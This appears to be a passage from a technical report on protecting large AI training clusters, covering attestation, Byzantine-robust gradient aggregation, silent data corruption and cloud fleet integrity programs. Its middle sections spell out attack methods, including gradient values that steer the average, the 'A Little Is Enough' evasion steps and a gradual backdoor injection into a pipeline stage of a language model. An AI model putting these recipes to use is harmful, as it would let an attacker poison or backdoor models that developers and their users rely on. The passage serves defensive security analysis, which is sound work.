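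The older checkpoint may not be intact either. A server with a shared checkpoint key and write access to the storage could have altered an old file, and the altered file would still decrypt correctly. The owner should record a hash of each checkpoint outside the cluster when the run saves it.

### Would proof of location have helped?

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to require evidence of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues recommend this, or a stricter rule under which only specific CPUs in places known to be secure receive secrets. Intel likewise suggests that, during attestation, platform owners identify the platforms they control.

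Ordinary attestation doesn't include a machine's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a TDX quote from Google's cloud has no signature from Google about where the machine is, so someone could boot Google's published firmware in a basement and get a quote that looks the same. Azure and Amazon do sign a statement about location, but within their own attestation systems.

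Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU. If the operator suspects that a key has leaked, an SGX factory reset gives the machine a new identity and invalidates the old endorsements. According to the post, the tools for this hadn't shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent. In the Proof of Cloud project, human witnesses confirm that a specific provider controls specific hardware. This doesn't scale, according to the post, because somebody has to check each CPU. But a developer inspecting 2,048 servers before a run would do much the same work anyway.

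Such proof would have helped the networks that the researchers attacked, where a valid quote could be enough to join from anywhere. It adds less to a training cluster with a device list, which already rejects unknown CPUs. If an attacker steals the key of a listed CPU, the operator's endorsement still matches, because the forged quote carries the same identity. Measuring network delay doesn't solve this either, because a machine can relay the challenge to a proxy in an approved place, as Alpay and Alpay acknowledge. Their timing fingerprint is meant to expose the proxy, but, as described earlier, it has a weakness against hostile hosts.

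Location evidence is therefore mostly useful for keeping out attackers who can't enter the building. An operator that wants the weights already has access, as does anyone who can compel it to cooperate. The post describes legal orders as a greater worry than technicians, because a physical attack requires several people who might talk, while a national security letter (a US demand for records that usually comes with a gag order) can stay secret from the customer. Spreading the run over providers in several countries makes this worse if each holds a full copy of the model, since any one government could then obtain it.

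Physical controls on the servers protect better than attestation against someone with access to the building. These include locked racks, tamper seals, cameras watched by the developer's own staff, and a rule that nobody opens a server alone. If a seal breaks, the developer should remove the server from the run before its next re-check, because the server will probably pass that check.

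## How one malicious worker can corrupt training through its gradients

An attacker who controls a server can damage the model as well as steal it, because a false gradient from one worker changes every worker's copy of the model. Encryption doesn't help, because the malicious worker is a cluster member with valid keys.

### Why plain averaging has no defense

Take a model with a single weight and four workers. Three honest workers send gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and the fourth sends −7. The average is

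(1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 7) / 4 = −1

Suppose three honest workers send gradient values that add up to 3, so their average is +1. If a malicious fourth worker sends −7, the average becomes −1, and the update has the right size but the wrong direction. The attacker can produce any other average the same way. To make the average of n workers equal U when the honest values add up to S, it sends nU − S, which here is 4 × (−1) − 3 = −7.

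The general result comes from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. It covers every rule of the form

F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ

where Vᵢ is the gradient from worker i and the λᵢ are fixed, non-zero numbers. One bad worker can make F equal any vector it likes. Adding honest workers doesn't help, since the attacker only has to send a larger vector. Researchers call such a worker *Byzantine*, meaning that it may do anything at all, from crashing to lying.

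The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the other workers send. A ring all-reduce reveals part of this, because the last worker to add to a chunk of the gradient has just received the sum of the other workers' contributions. In a ring of 128, a malicious worker is last for 1/128 of the gradient and can set that part exactly. For the rest, it can add a large vector without knowing the other workers' values, which is enough to ruin the training step.

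Training programs usually cap the length of the averaged gradient (*gradient clipping*), so a single step can't move the weights very far. But clipping doesn't change the average's direction, which a malicious worker can still determine by sending a gradient much longer than the others. Such crude sabotage should be easy to notice, because the loss, which measures the model's error, jumps.

### Rules that ignore outliers

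The usual remedy is to replace the average with a rule that extreme values can't move. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the workers' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, which gives 0.9 for the four values above. A *trimmed mean* drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad workers the rule should withstand. With f = 1, it also gives 0.9.

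*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one worker's whole vector. Each vector gets a score

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 vectors closest to Vᵢ, and the vector with the lowest score wins. Suppose a fifth worker honestly sends 1.1. With f = 1, each score covers the two nearest neighbors, so 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 while −7 scores about 125, and Krum chooses 1.1. Leaving out the distant vectors is essential. If the score covered all of them, one attacker could send an enormous vector that shifts the center of the group, and a second attacker could send the shifted center and win.

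*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes a weakness of Krum in large models. Two honest vectors differ slightly in every parameter, and over d parameters these differences add up to a distance of roughly √d times the typical difference. An attacker can imitate an honest vector almost everywhere and put the whole distance into one parameter. For a server that holds 25 billion parameters, that distance is about 160,000 times the typical difference.

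*Bulyan* closes this gap in two steps. It applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors, then, for each parameter, averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. The second step discards the one extreme value that gets past Krum.

| Rule | Condition | Bad copies it can withstand out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | f = 0 | 0 |
| Median or trimmed mean | f < n/2 | 63 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 62 |
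| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 31 |

The counts in the table are copies of the model, using the earlier pipeline example of 128 copies on 16 servers each. One bad server spoils its copy because the other 15 use its output. Twenty bad servers in random positions would spoil about 19 copies. If 5% of the servers were bad, they would spoil about 72 copies, more than any of these rules can withstand. An attacker who could choose the positions would need only 64 servers, or 3%, to defeat every rule.

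The guarantees also depend on conditions that large training runs may not meet. Krum's proof requires

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where σ is the noise in each parameter, ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient, and η depends on n and f. With 128 copies and one bad one, η is about 16, so the noise in each copy's gradient has to be less than a sixteenth of the gradient's length. Each copy sees only 1/128 of the batch, so a real run would probably miss this by a wide margin. For the median and trimmed mean, the best error guarantees assume a strongly convex objective, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) notes. That means a bowl-shaped loss with one minimum, which a language model doesn't have.

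### Attacks that stay within normal variation

Honest gradients differ from one another because the workers train on different data. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that a group of attackers can hide inside this variation:

1. The m bad workers first train honestly on their own data and use the results to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across all n workers.
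2. They work out how many honest workers they need on their side to control the median, which is s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m.
3. They find the largest z for which φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At that z, about s honest workers will probably have values even further out.
4. They all send μ + zσ.

With 24 bad workers out of 50, s is 2 and (50 − 2)/50 is 0.96, so z is 1.75. Each false value looks like an honest one, but all the false values are off in the same direction, at every step and in every parameter.

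Baruch and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with about a million parameters and 51 workers. With 20% of the workers malicious and z = 1, the model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean. Plain averaging lost the least, 28%, because the honest majority diluted the false values. In a backdoor test with 24% malicious workers, the attackers trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appeared in the image. The attack worked on 81 to 95% of such images under the three robust rules, and on 7% under averaging.

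Averaging is still unsafe. When the attackers chose larger deviations on a simpler task, their backdoor worked every time against averaging. A single worker can also corrupt the average by sending one huge vector.

The attack is much less suited to a lone attacker. With one bad copy out of 128, s is 64 and the formula gives z = 0, which allows no deviation that would get past a trimmed mean. Krum is the exception because it uses a single worker's vector as the whole update. In the same experiments, the model trained with Krum lost 33% of its accuracy when 5% of the workers were bad.

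The main reply is to reduce the variation. The published abstract of *A Little Is Enough* says the attack depends on high enough variance between the workers' gradients. Larger batches reduce that variance, and so does *momentum*, a running average of each worker's recent gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) applies the robust rules to the workers' momentums instead of their gradients. If the noise is independent from step to step and each average keeps a fraction β of its previous value, the spread shrinks by a factor of

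√((1 − β) / (1 + β))

which is about 0.23 for β = 0.9. The attackers' hiding place shrinks with it, but doesn't disappear.

### Why these rules fit badly with all-reduce

A robust rule needs each worker's values separately, but an all-reduce produces only their sums. In the pipeline example, the gradient for one stage takes up 51 GB, and a ring all-reduce has each of the 128 servers send about 101 GB per step. If each server instead collected everyone's full gradient, it would receive 6.4 TB, about 64 times as much.

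The servers can avoid most of that by dividing the work. Each one takes 1/128 of the parameters, receives the other servers' values for those, computes the medians and sends them back. This takes about the same traffic as an all-reduce, but each server alone decides its share of the result, so a malicious one can report any medians it likes. Blanchard and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a reliable central server, which a large run doesn't have. Having several servers compute each share would restore some protection but add traffic.

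The rules also waste work. Krum keeps one copy's gradient and discards the other 127, so the noise in the update is about 11 times as large as with averaging. With normally distributed noise, the median needs about 57% more data to be as accurate as an average. A trimmed mean that drops only the highest and lowest of 128 values loses almost no accuracy, so it would be the most practical choice for a developer who expects one or two bad servers, although it still needs the separate values from each copy.

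### Activations that no other worker computes

Pipeline stages send intermediate results, called *activations*, forward and gradients back, and both are harder to check. No other worker computes the same values, because the 127 other copies of the model work on different text, so there are no duplicates to take a median of. Tensor parallelism has a similar weakness at every layer, because the layer adds up the workers' partial results and one bad result can change the layer's output to any value.

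Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research, which develops training across untrusted computers, tested attacks on this traffic in *SENTINEL* (2026). Their main experiments trained a 600-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps on 128 workers, eight for each of 16 stages. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of those attacked at the same time.

| False values | Sent in place of | Final loss, no checks | Final loss with SENTINEL |
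|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| All zeros | Activations | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | Activations | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Noise within the normal range | Activations | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Noise within the normal range | Gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 |
| 1% of signs flipped | Gradients | 3.98 | 3.99 |

A model guessing uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would get a loss of 11.76, so the zeros destroyed the training. The noise attack did far more damage through activations than through gradients.

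SENTINEL puts a trusted verifier between consecutive stages. The verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through, measures in four ways how far each worker's new values are from that average, and flags any worker that exceeds a threshold. It usually banned attackers within about seven steps. But it missed every worker that flipped the signs of gradients, and those attacks left the loss 0.07 to 0.17 higher than in a clean run. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do limited harm, which is a fair argument about sabotage. In a test with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, the checks found 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without attacks.

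The design also assumes that workers in the first and last stages are honest, that malicious workers are a minority at every stage, and that training is clean for about 1,000 steps before the checks begin. In an attested cluster, the receiving server could run the checks itself, which avoids adding machines that can read the traffic.

A worker with a subtler aim can leave the loss almost unchanged. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor from one of four pipeline stages in Llama-3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, while the other stages fine-tuned it honestly on financial conversations. The attack has an offline and an online phase:

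1. Before the run, the attacker takes the same starting model, freezes the other three stages, and trains its own stage to answer dangerous requests whenever a trigger word appears. Subtracting the original weights from the result gives a direction, Δ.
2. During the run, it adds 0.1 × Δ to its stage's weights every 25 steps, until it has added the whole of Δ.

The fine-tuned model then answered 94% of unsafe prompts that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% after clean fine-tuning. The validation loss barely changed. Safety training afterward reduced the attack's success rate only to about 60%. When the attacker instead added all of Δ at the start, safety training erased the backdoor.

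The experiment was small, and the attacker held a quarter of the model. The attacker also needed a full copy of the starting weights and the exact division into stages. In the example cluster, a bad server could alter its own weights, but the 127 other servers holding the same stage wouldn't share the change. Comparing hashes of the stage across these servers before saving a checkpoint would stop the altered version from becoming the final model.

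To change the other copies, the attacker has to go through the averaged gradient. With the simple update rule, adding

−128 × 0.1 × Δ / η

to its own gradient, where η is now the step size, would shift every copy by 0.1 × Δ. Clipping and the more complex optimizers that large runs use would make such precise control harder. Nobody seems to have published a test of this version.

### Chips that miscalculate without warning

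Hardware faults can do some of the same damage by accident. *Silent data corruption* (SDC) occurs when a chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), SDC caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training and appeared every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini. Meta's share is about six cases in 54 days, or one every nine days. Both companies' figures include only detected cases.

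The loss doesn't reliably reveal corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can stay similar while the weights drift away from their correct values, and that models on different nodes can drift apart. Drift between nodes is easy to find by comparing hashes, because servers that hold the same stage should have identical weights after each update. A wrong gradient is harder to find because averaging gives every copy the same error.

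In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately corrupted matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the model, some caused brief spikes in the loss or gradient norm, and others pushed the weights off course permanently. Their detector repeats the latest training step when it finds one of these signs.

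In *TrainSDC* (2026), the detectors work before the update, so a bad step never reaches the weights. One of them recomputes part of the attention calculation, and another watches for unusual growth in the activations. The share of faults that they caught depended on how many numbers each fault corrupted:

| Numbers corrupted | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
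| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

They raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. If each of the example cluster's 128 copies independently had false alarms at that rate, about 8% of steps would include at least one, and the whole run would wait while the affected copy repeated its work. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single alarm.

Tests like these depend on realistic faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* points out that earlier studies mostly used invented error patterns, data from CPUs or simplified chips. It instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-center GPU to find out what real errors look like. None of the detectors is much use against a malicious server, because the server can switch off any check it runs on itself.

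### What attestation adds and omits

Attestation makes deliberate attacks harder because it keeps out modified training programs. An attacker has to break into a server that has already passed attestation, forge evidence, or get a modified build onto the approved list. If attestation limits the attacker to one or two servers, attacks that need 20% of the workers become much less relevant.

A passing attestation verdict is not evidence that a GPU's arithmetic is correct. A GPU with a defective circuit boots the same firmware as a healthy one and produces the same measurements. The verdict also does not cover what a hijacked program does after it loads.

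Poisoned training data is a separate problem. The developer can put a signed list of file hashes in the measured image and have each worker reject any training file that isn't on it. This stops a server's operator from swapping files, but it doesn't catch text that was poisoned before the developer approved it. Recomputing the gradient doesn't catch it either, because an honest worker gets the same harmful gradient from that text.

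### Checking the work and what it costs

At $2 per GPU-hour, a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs costs about $42 million. The most thorough check is to have two servers do every computation and compare the results. This takes half the machines, as Dolatabadi and colleagues note, so it would double the bill or halve the speed. The check fails only if the attacker controls both servers or if both make the same mistake.

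Spot checks are cheaper. If another server recomputes a random fraction p of the work, a worker that cheats in M steps gets caught with probability

1 − (1 − p)^M

Rechecking 1% of the work costs about $420,000 for the whole run and has a 95% chance of catching a worker that cheats in 300 steps. The chance is just under 10% for a worker that cheats in ten steps, the number of injections in the backdoor experiment. Raising that chance to 95% would mean rechecking 26% of the work, for about $11 million.

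A server that holds the same pipeline stage in another copy of the model is a convenient checker because it already has the weights. It should get the inputs from the suspect's neighbors, since the suspect could supply false ones. The suspect must also commit to its result, for instance by publishing a hash, before it learns whether anyone will check that step.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a protected environment on the CPU to check GPUs that have no confidential mode. The aim is to prove that a company added the privacy noise it promised during training. The GPU computes the gradients, and the CPU adds the noise, keeps the model and recomputes randomly chosen steps. For fine-tuning language models, this added 4.4 to 14.9% to the training time, while running everything inside the protected CPU environment took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long.

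Their design also allows for differences between honest results. CPUs and GPUs round differently and add numbers in different orders, so a checker that required identical results would reject honest work. However, any tolerance gives a cheater room for small changes. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the discrepancies in the checked steps and stop the run when the total exceeds a limit. When one discrepancy is unusually large, the CPU repeats the calculation at higher precision. Servers with identical GPUs and software could probably avoid much of this problem by using settings that make the results match bit for bit.

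Ge and colleagues chose to tolerate up to 50 dishonest steps because cheating on so few steps hardly improved the company's model. That threshold works against a company that cheats to improve performance, but not against a saboteur, whose backdoor may need far fewer steps. They limit their claim to the attacks they tested.

Replay from logs postpones most of the cost until something raises suspicion. The cluster records the order of the data, the random seeds and a hash of each worker's gradient, so that an auditor can later recompute a suspect's work. Replaying a single copy also requires the weights at each step, which the auditor can rebuild from a checkpoint and the averaged gradients. Storing those gradients would take about 3.5 petabytes a day, assuming 20 seconds per step. Recomputing a day of one copy's work would then cost about $6,000. Without the stored gradients, the auditor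 would have to rerun the whole cluster, at about $790,000 per day of training.

| Method | Extra cost on a 54-day run | When it finds a false gradient | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute everything twice | About $42 million | Before the update, if the run waits | Price |
| Recheck 1% at random | About $420,000 | Seconds or minutes later | Attacks that take only a few steps |
| Detect anomalies, then repeat the step | Small, apart from false alarms | Before the update | Small errors, and servers that check themselves |
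| Replay from logs | Storage, plus about $6,000 per copy for each day replayed | Possibly weeks later | Somebody has to suspect the right period |

For the example cluster, comparing weight hashes at every checkpoint and randomly rechecking 1% of the work seem worth the money, mostly because they catch faulty chips as well as attackers. Keeping the stored gradients for a week or two, instead of the whole run, would limit the logs to 25 to 50 petabytes. A careful attacker who needs only ten steps would still get past the random checks about nine times in ten, and once the gradients are deleted, auditing the attacker's work would require rerunning the whole cluster's computation.

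## What existing fleet integrity programs check, and what they leave out

Large cloud companies already verify far more machines than a training cluster contains. They do it mainly to protect their own services, because a server that boots altered firmware could read customers' data. In most of these programs, the company that owns the machines also writes the policy and runs the verifier.

### Google's Titan chips and job checks

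Google installs Titan, a microcontroller it designed, in servers, network equipment and other data center devices. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan sits between a processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's startup firmware, and holds the processor in reset until it has checked the firmware's signature. The processor can be a server's CPU, its management controller or an AI accelerator. Each Titan generates its own secret at the factory, in a room with no people in it, and Google keeps the matching public keys in a registry so it can recognize a chip it didn't make.

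Every Google production machine needs a credential to communicate with the others. Google encrypts the credential so that Titan decrypts it only if the machine has booted the approved software. Google calls this implicit attestation, since a machine that can use its credential must have booted the approved software. When researchers find a flaw in the kernel, Google issues new credentials that only machines booted into the patched kernel can decrypt and revokes the old ones. Unpatched machines then drop out of their clusters without anyone looking for them. A training cluster could do the same with the key for a new epoch.

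Google also challenges machines directly. Its *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* covers servers with several roots of trust, such as one for the CPU and another for a network card with its own processors. Before the job scheduler gives such a server work, it sends a nonce to each root of trust and compares the answers with a signed policy for that machine. The policy lists each root of trust's identity, firmware version, expected measurements and position in the machine.

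Google stores the policy on the machine and sends the revocation list to the verifiers in advance, so the check doesn't depend on any outside service when a job starts. That dependence is the weakness of a verifier that has to query NVIDIA.

A machine that fails gets no jobs or user data, and an automated system tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, so Google automatically stops any rollout that causes a growing number of failures.

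Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* covers the jobs themselves, which the Borg system assigns to machines. By default, a job can start only if someone other than the author has reviewed its code and Google's build system has compiled it from the recorded source. An engineer can override this check in an emergency by giving a written reason, which Google logs. At least once a day, another process compares running jobs with the current policies, but it only notifies the owners of jobs that no longer comply.

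Google makes an exception for iterative development of machine-learning code, which doesn't suit human review before every deployment. It uses other controls there but doesn't describe them. The exception may well cover some training programs, which read the weights.

These checks run on Google clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each, compared with 2,048 servers in the example cluster. Most of the documents date from May 2024, but Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still describe Binary Authorization as current practice.

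### Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes the Host Attestation Service, a verifier that runs in a locked-down environment in each Azure cluster. A host sends the boot log from its TPM, and the service checks that secure boot is on with the right keys, that debugging is off, and that the host has the right policy for approving drivers. A host that passes receives credentials that only it can decrypt.

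Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes a second chip that extends the check to other parts of the server. This root of trust compares the firmware of the host, the management controller and peripherals such as network cards with a list of authorized versions, then reports to the Host Attestation Service.

If a host fails verification, Microsoft blocks all its communications and investigates the cause before the host can return. This takes longer than Google's automatic reinstallation but should preserve more evidence of an attack. Microsoft puts thousands of hosts through maintenance every day and verifies them before they rejoin.

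AWS puts the verifier inside the server. *The components of the Nitro System* describes a separate card, the Nitro Controller, that first verifies its own software. It then checks the BIOS, the management controller's firmware and all other system firmware before releasing the CPUs from reset. If the Nitro Controller's software has changed, the keys for the next stage of booting stay locked and AWS removes the server from service. AWS describes Nitro as the platform for all its modern compute instances but doesn't say how many servers use it.

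Nitro can also reveal problems while the server is running. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor only responds to commands and never initiates communication with the rest of the system. If it ever tries to, AWS treats the attempt as a firmware flaw or a possible break-in and alerts its operators. A training cluster could use similar rules, such as an alarm when a server contacts an address outside the cluster.

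The Nitro cards encrypt network traffic between compatible servers and hold the keys. A developer who relies on this encryption is trusting the cards, just as they would trust a DPU that encrypts for a server.

### Meta, NVIDIA and Caliptra

Meta's published work is mostly about stolen credentials. Smith's *Securing Meta's Production PKI Credentials* describes millions of hosts and billions of active credentials that last up to three months. Anyone with root access to a host can copy a badly stored credential and use it elsewhere. Meta was therefore adding TPMs with platform attestation, faster ways to revoke credentials, and limits on the IP addresses that can use them, but Smith describes the program as still being built.

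NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence, a service for other companies' fleets. The owner installs a program on each server that collects signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to NRAS, NVIDIA's hosted verifier. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on demand and shows each result as a pass or fail on a dashboard. Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper. NVIDIA says it drew on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, but it doesn't say how many GPUs the service attests.

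Fleet Intelligence's program on the server can't change any settings, so a GPU that fails a check presumably keeps working until the owner removes it. Fleet Intelligence helps find altered or outdated GPUs, but the owner has to connect its results to a scheduler or key broker to keep secrets from those GPUs.

Programs like these can use Caliptra, a root of trust built into the processor chip itself. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA designed it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs (SiliconANGLE, 2022). A separate root of trust communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard, where an attacker with physical access could insert a device. Google includes this attack in its threat model and is using Caliptra to develop a defense. It also lists Caliptra, alongside Titan, as the root of trust for each chip package. Caliptra only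 supplies evidence, so the owner still needs a verifier and a policy.

The table compares the programs with an eight-GPU confidential server.

| Program | Who runs the verifier | What it covers | Checks after boot | What a pass releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's job scheduler | CPUs, network cards and other devices with a root of trust | Before each job; job code at least daily | Jobs, user data and short-lived credentials |
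| Microsoft | Microsoft, in each Azure cluster | Hosts, management controllers and peripherals | Alerts about unapproved drivers | Credentials for joining the fleet |
| AWS Nitro | The controller in each server | System firmware and the hypervisor | Alarm if the hypervisor starts a conversation | The CPUs, which can then boot |
| Meta (in progress) | Meta | Hosts with TPMs | Limits on where credentials work | Production credentials |
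| NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence | NVIDIA | Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | Daily or on demand | Nothing |
| Confidential GPU server | NVIDIA, Intel or the customer | The confidential VM and its GPUs | Usually none | The customer's decryption keys |

The operators' programs re-check more often and cover more devices than the confidential server, but only the confidential server releases keys that belong to someone other than the operator. Its main weakness is how rarely it checks (fourth column). NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at startup, which is far too seldom for a run that lasts weeks.

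### Proving a machine to its owner and to an outsider

When an operator checks its own fleet, the checks don't need to guard against the operator. If a government made a cloud company install a doctored hypervisor, the company would add the new hash to its policy, and every server that booted that hypervisor would pass. Google's code reviews would stop a single employee from doing this, but not Google itself.

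The Trusted Computing Group divides a cloud verifier's policy into hardware and software checks. The hardware checks cover questions such as whether an approved vendor made the device and whether it is in the expected data center. The software checks cover whether the code came from an approved repository and is the intended version for that machine. The operator can answer these questions because it controls the purchasing, the buildings and the software. A customer sees almost none of this, so a signed statement that all 2,048 servers passed would only show that the operator was satisfied with them.

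It also matters who made the root of trust. If a chip company makes the device and a cloud company runs it, both would have to cooperate to deceive the customer. All three programs lack this separation, because Google designs Titan, Amazon designs the Nitro cards, and the certificates in Cerberus lead to Microsoft. A developer that rents NVIDIA GPUs from an independent cloud company still has this separation, at least for the GPUs.

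An outsider may not be able to interpret the boot evidence. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that some vendors don't document their boot log formats, and that verifying some of Intel's measurements requires proprietary documentation. The log's event descriptions aren't included in the hash, so someone can change them without affecting the signed value.

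Cloud companies do give customers some evidence. AWS lets them prove which software an instance booted, a feature that *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) dates to 2025. Google runs a verifier for customers' confidential VMs. In both cases the customer still depends on the cloud company, either for the device that signs the evidence or for the verdict. Lambda, which rents out whole GPU servers, gives customers access to the server's TPM so they can attest the machine themselves. This is closer to what a developer needs, but it covers only one server at a time.

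AWS instead argues that its staff have no access. Wilson says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read an instance's memory. He cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, contract terms, and a 330,000-line machine-checked proof for the code that isolates VMs from one another. This is serious evidence about the design, but it doesn't show a customer which code a particular server is running, so the customer has to trust that AWS deployed the code it verified.

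Many customers would reasonably accept having to trust their cloud company. In *Move fast, make shit*, the blogger deeglaze argues that they have to trust it anyway, and that confidential computing mainly makes violations harder to carry out and easier to discover. The company controls scheduling, so it could send a chosen customer's job to a machine whose secrets it had already extracted.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that operators also can't assume a tenant's workload is harmless. A tenant with full control of a server might leave altered firmware behind for the next tenant. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, which manages such servers, checks a host when it arrives and again after each tenant leaves. But NVIDIA describes the controller's method as "trust on first use", meaning the first measurements from a type of machine become its reference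 values. If the first machine of a type arrives with altered firmware, the controller will treat the altered version as normal.

The operator and the tenant both need to check the same machines, each with its own policy and verifier. The operator's check can't replace the tenant's, however thorough it is.

### Whole-cluster attestation and confidential deployments

Of the programs above, Google's comes closest to controlling the start of a training run. If a training job uses machines under this system, the scheduler should check each one before giving it work, and the job's credentials depend on that check. But Google's documents describe a separate result for each machine, with no combined result for the servers, GPUs and switches a job uses. Microsoft's and AWS's documents also describe checks on single machines.

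NVIDIA's multi-node work on Vera Rubin is aimed more directly at the problem, but Nertney and Gilson don't describe a customer that has trained a model this way in their talk abstract. The published performance tests of confidential GPUs described earlier cover at most eight GPUs in one server, or 1/2,048 of the example cluster.

Companies have announced several production deployments, but the announcements are hard to compare. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, reported in March that it had confidential computing in production on eight-GPU B200 servers, with encrypted NVLink and attestation of both CPUs and GPUs through Intel's service. It called itself "among the first" to do so but did not say how many GPUs it had deployed. Later that month, it announced early availability of a service for inference that releases the keys to a model's weights only to servers that pass attestation.

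The companies NVIDIA lists include Apple, for Private Cloud Compute, and Dell and SpaceXAI, which use Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' premises. NVIDIA also describes Google offering its Gemini models on confidential Blackwell GPUs in customers' own data centers. These accounts give no GPU counts, so they don't show which deployment is the largest. They are also mostly about running finished models, where one server can often work alone, so they don't show that thousands of servers can attest and train together.

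### What recent proposals ask for

The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 proposals first address software that customers can't see. Because nobody can audit every program, the group suggests that each vendor undergo one trusted audit that all cloud customers can use. Operators could also publish the programs they deploy, backed by an append-only log, so that they couldn't install a malicious version and hide it afterward.

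Microsoft has built part of this with its Code Transparency Service, which runs inside confidential computing environments and logs firmware from Microsoft's own teams and outside suppliers. Microsoft pairs the log with Caliptra and with audits under OCP-SAFE, an Open Compute Project program whose reviewers, according to Microsoft, are independent of both the device makers and the cloud companies. In the example of the doctored hypervisor, a customer that accepted only logged and audited versions would refuse to release its keys. Microsoft also plans to let Azure customers run their own logs, which would help those who don't want to rely on Microsoft's.

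NCC Group (2025) examined Meta's live system for summarizing WhatsApp messages, which uses AMD confidential VMs and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The source code review found no way to use the data for other purposes, but NCC Group added that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and program to be open source and covered by attestation. A training cluster has an easier task because the developer is the outsider. Its own training code can stay private, and only the operator's and vendors' code has to be open to inspection.

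NVIDIA's zero-trust design doesn't cover flaws in the application, attacks on availability, or the security of networks and storage outside the protected environment. Training sends gradients over those networks and saves checkpoints to that storage.

elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them. The essay's example is Anthropic, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. According to the essay, TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. A developer could train on a fully attested NVIDIA cluster and still have the weights stolen from a less protected system that serves the model.

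The Trusted Computing Group's last request is that nearly every failed check reflect a real problem, because one wrong signal can condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and the largest AI machines have almost no spare parts. Operators' existing programs can tolerate more errors. If one machine in 1,000 fails its check, a cloud company loses 0.1% of its capacity and moves the work elsewhere. At that rate, if a job needs 2,048 particular servers, all of them would pass only about 13% of the time.

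For the example cluster to have a 90% chance of passing on the first attempt, no more than one report in about 430,000 could fail for a harmless reason, compared with the one in 10,000 assumed so far. Retries would resolve most timeouts, so vendors should concentrate on faults that recur on every attempt, such as a missing reference file or an interrupted update.
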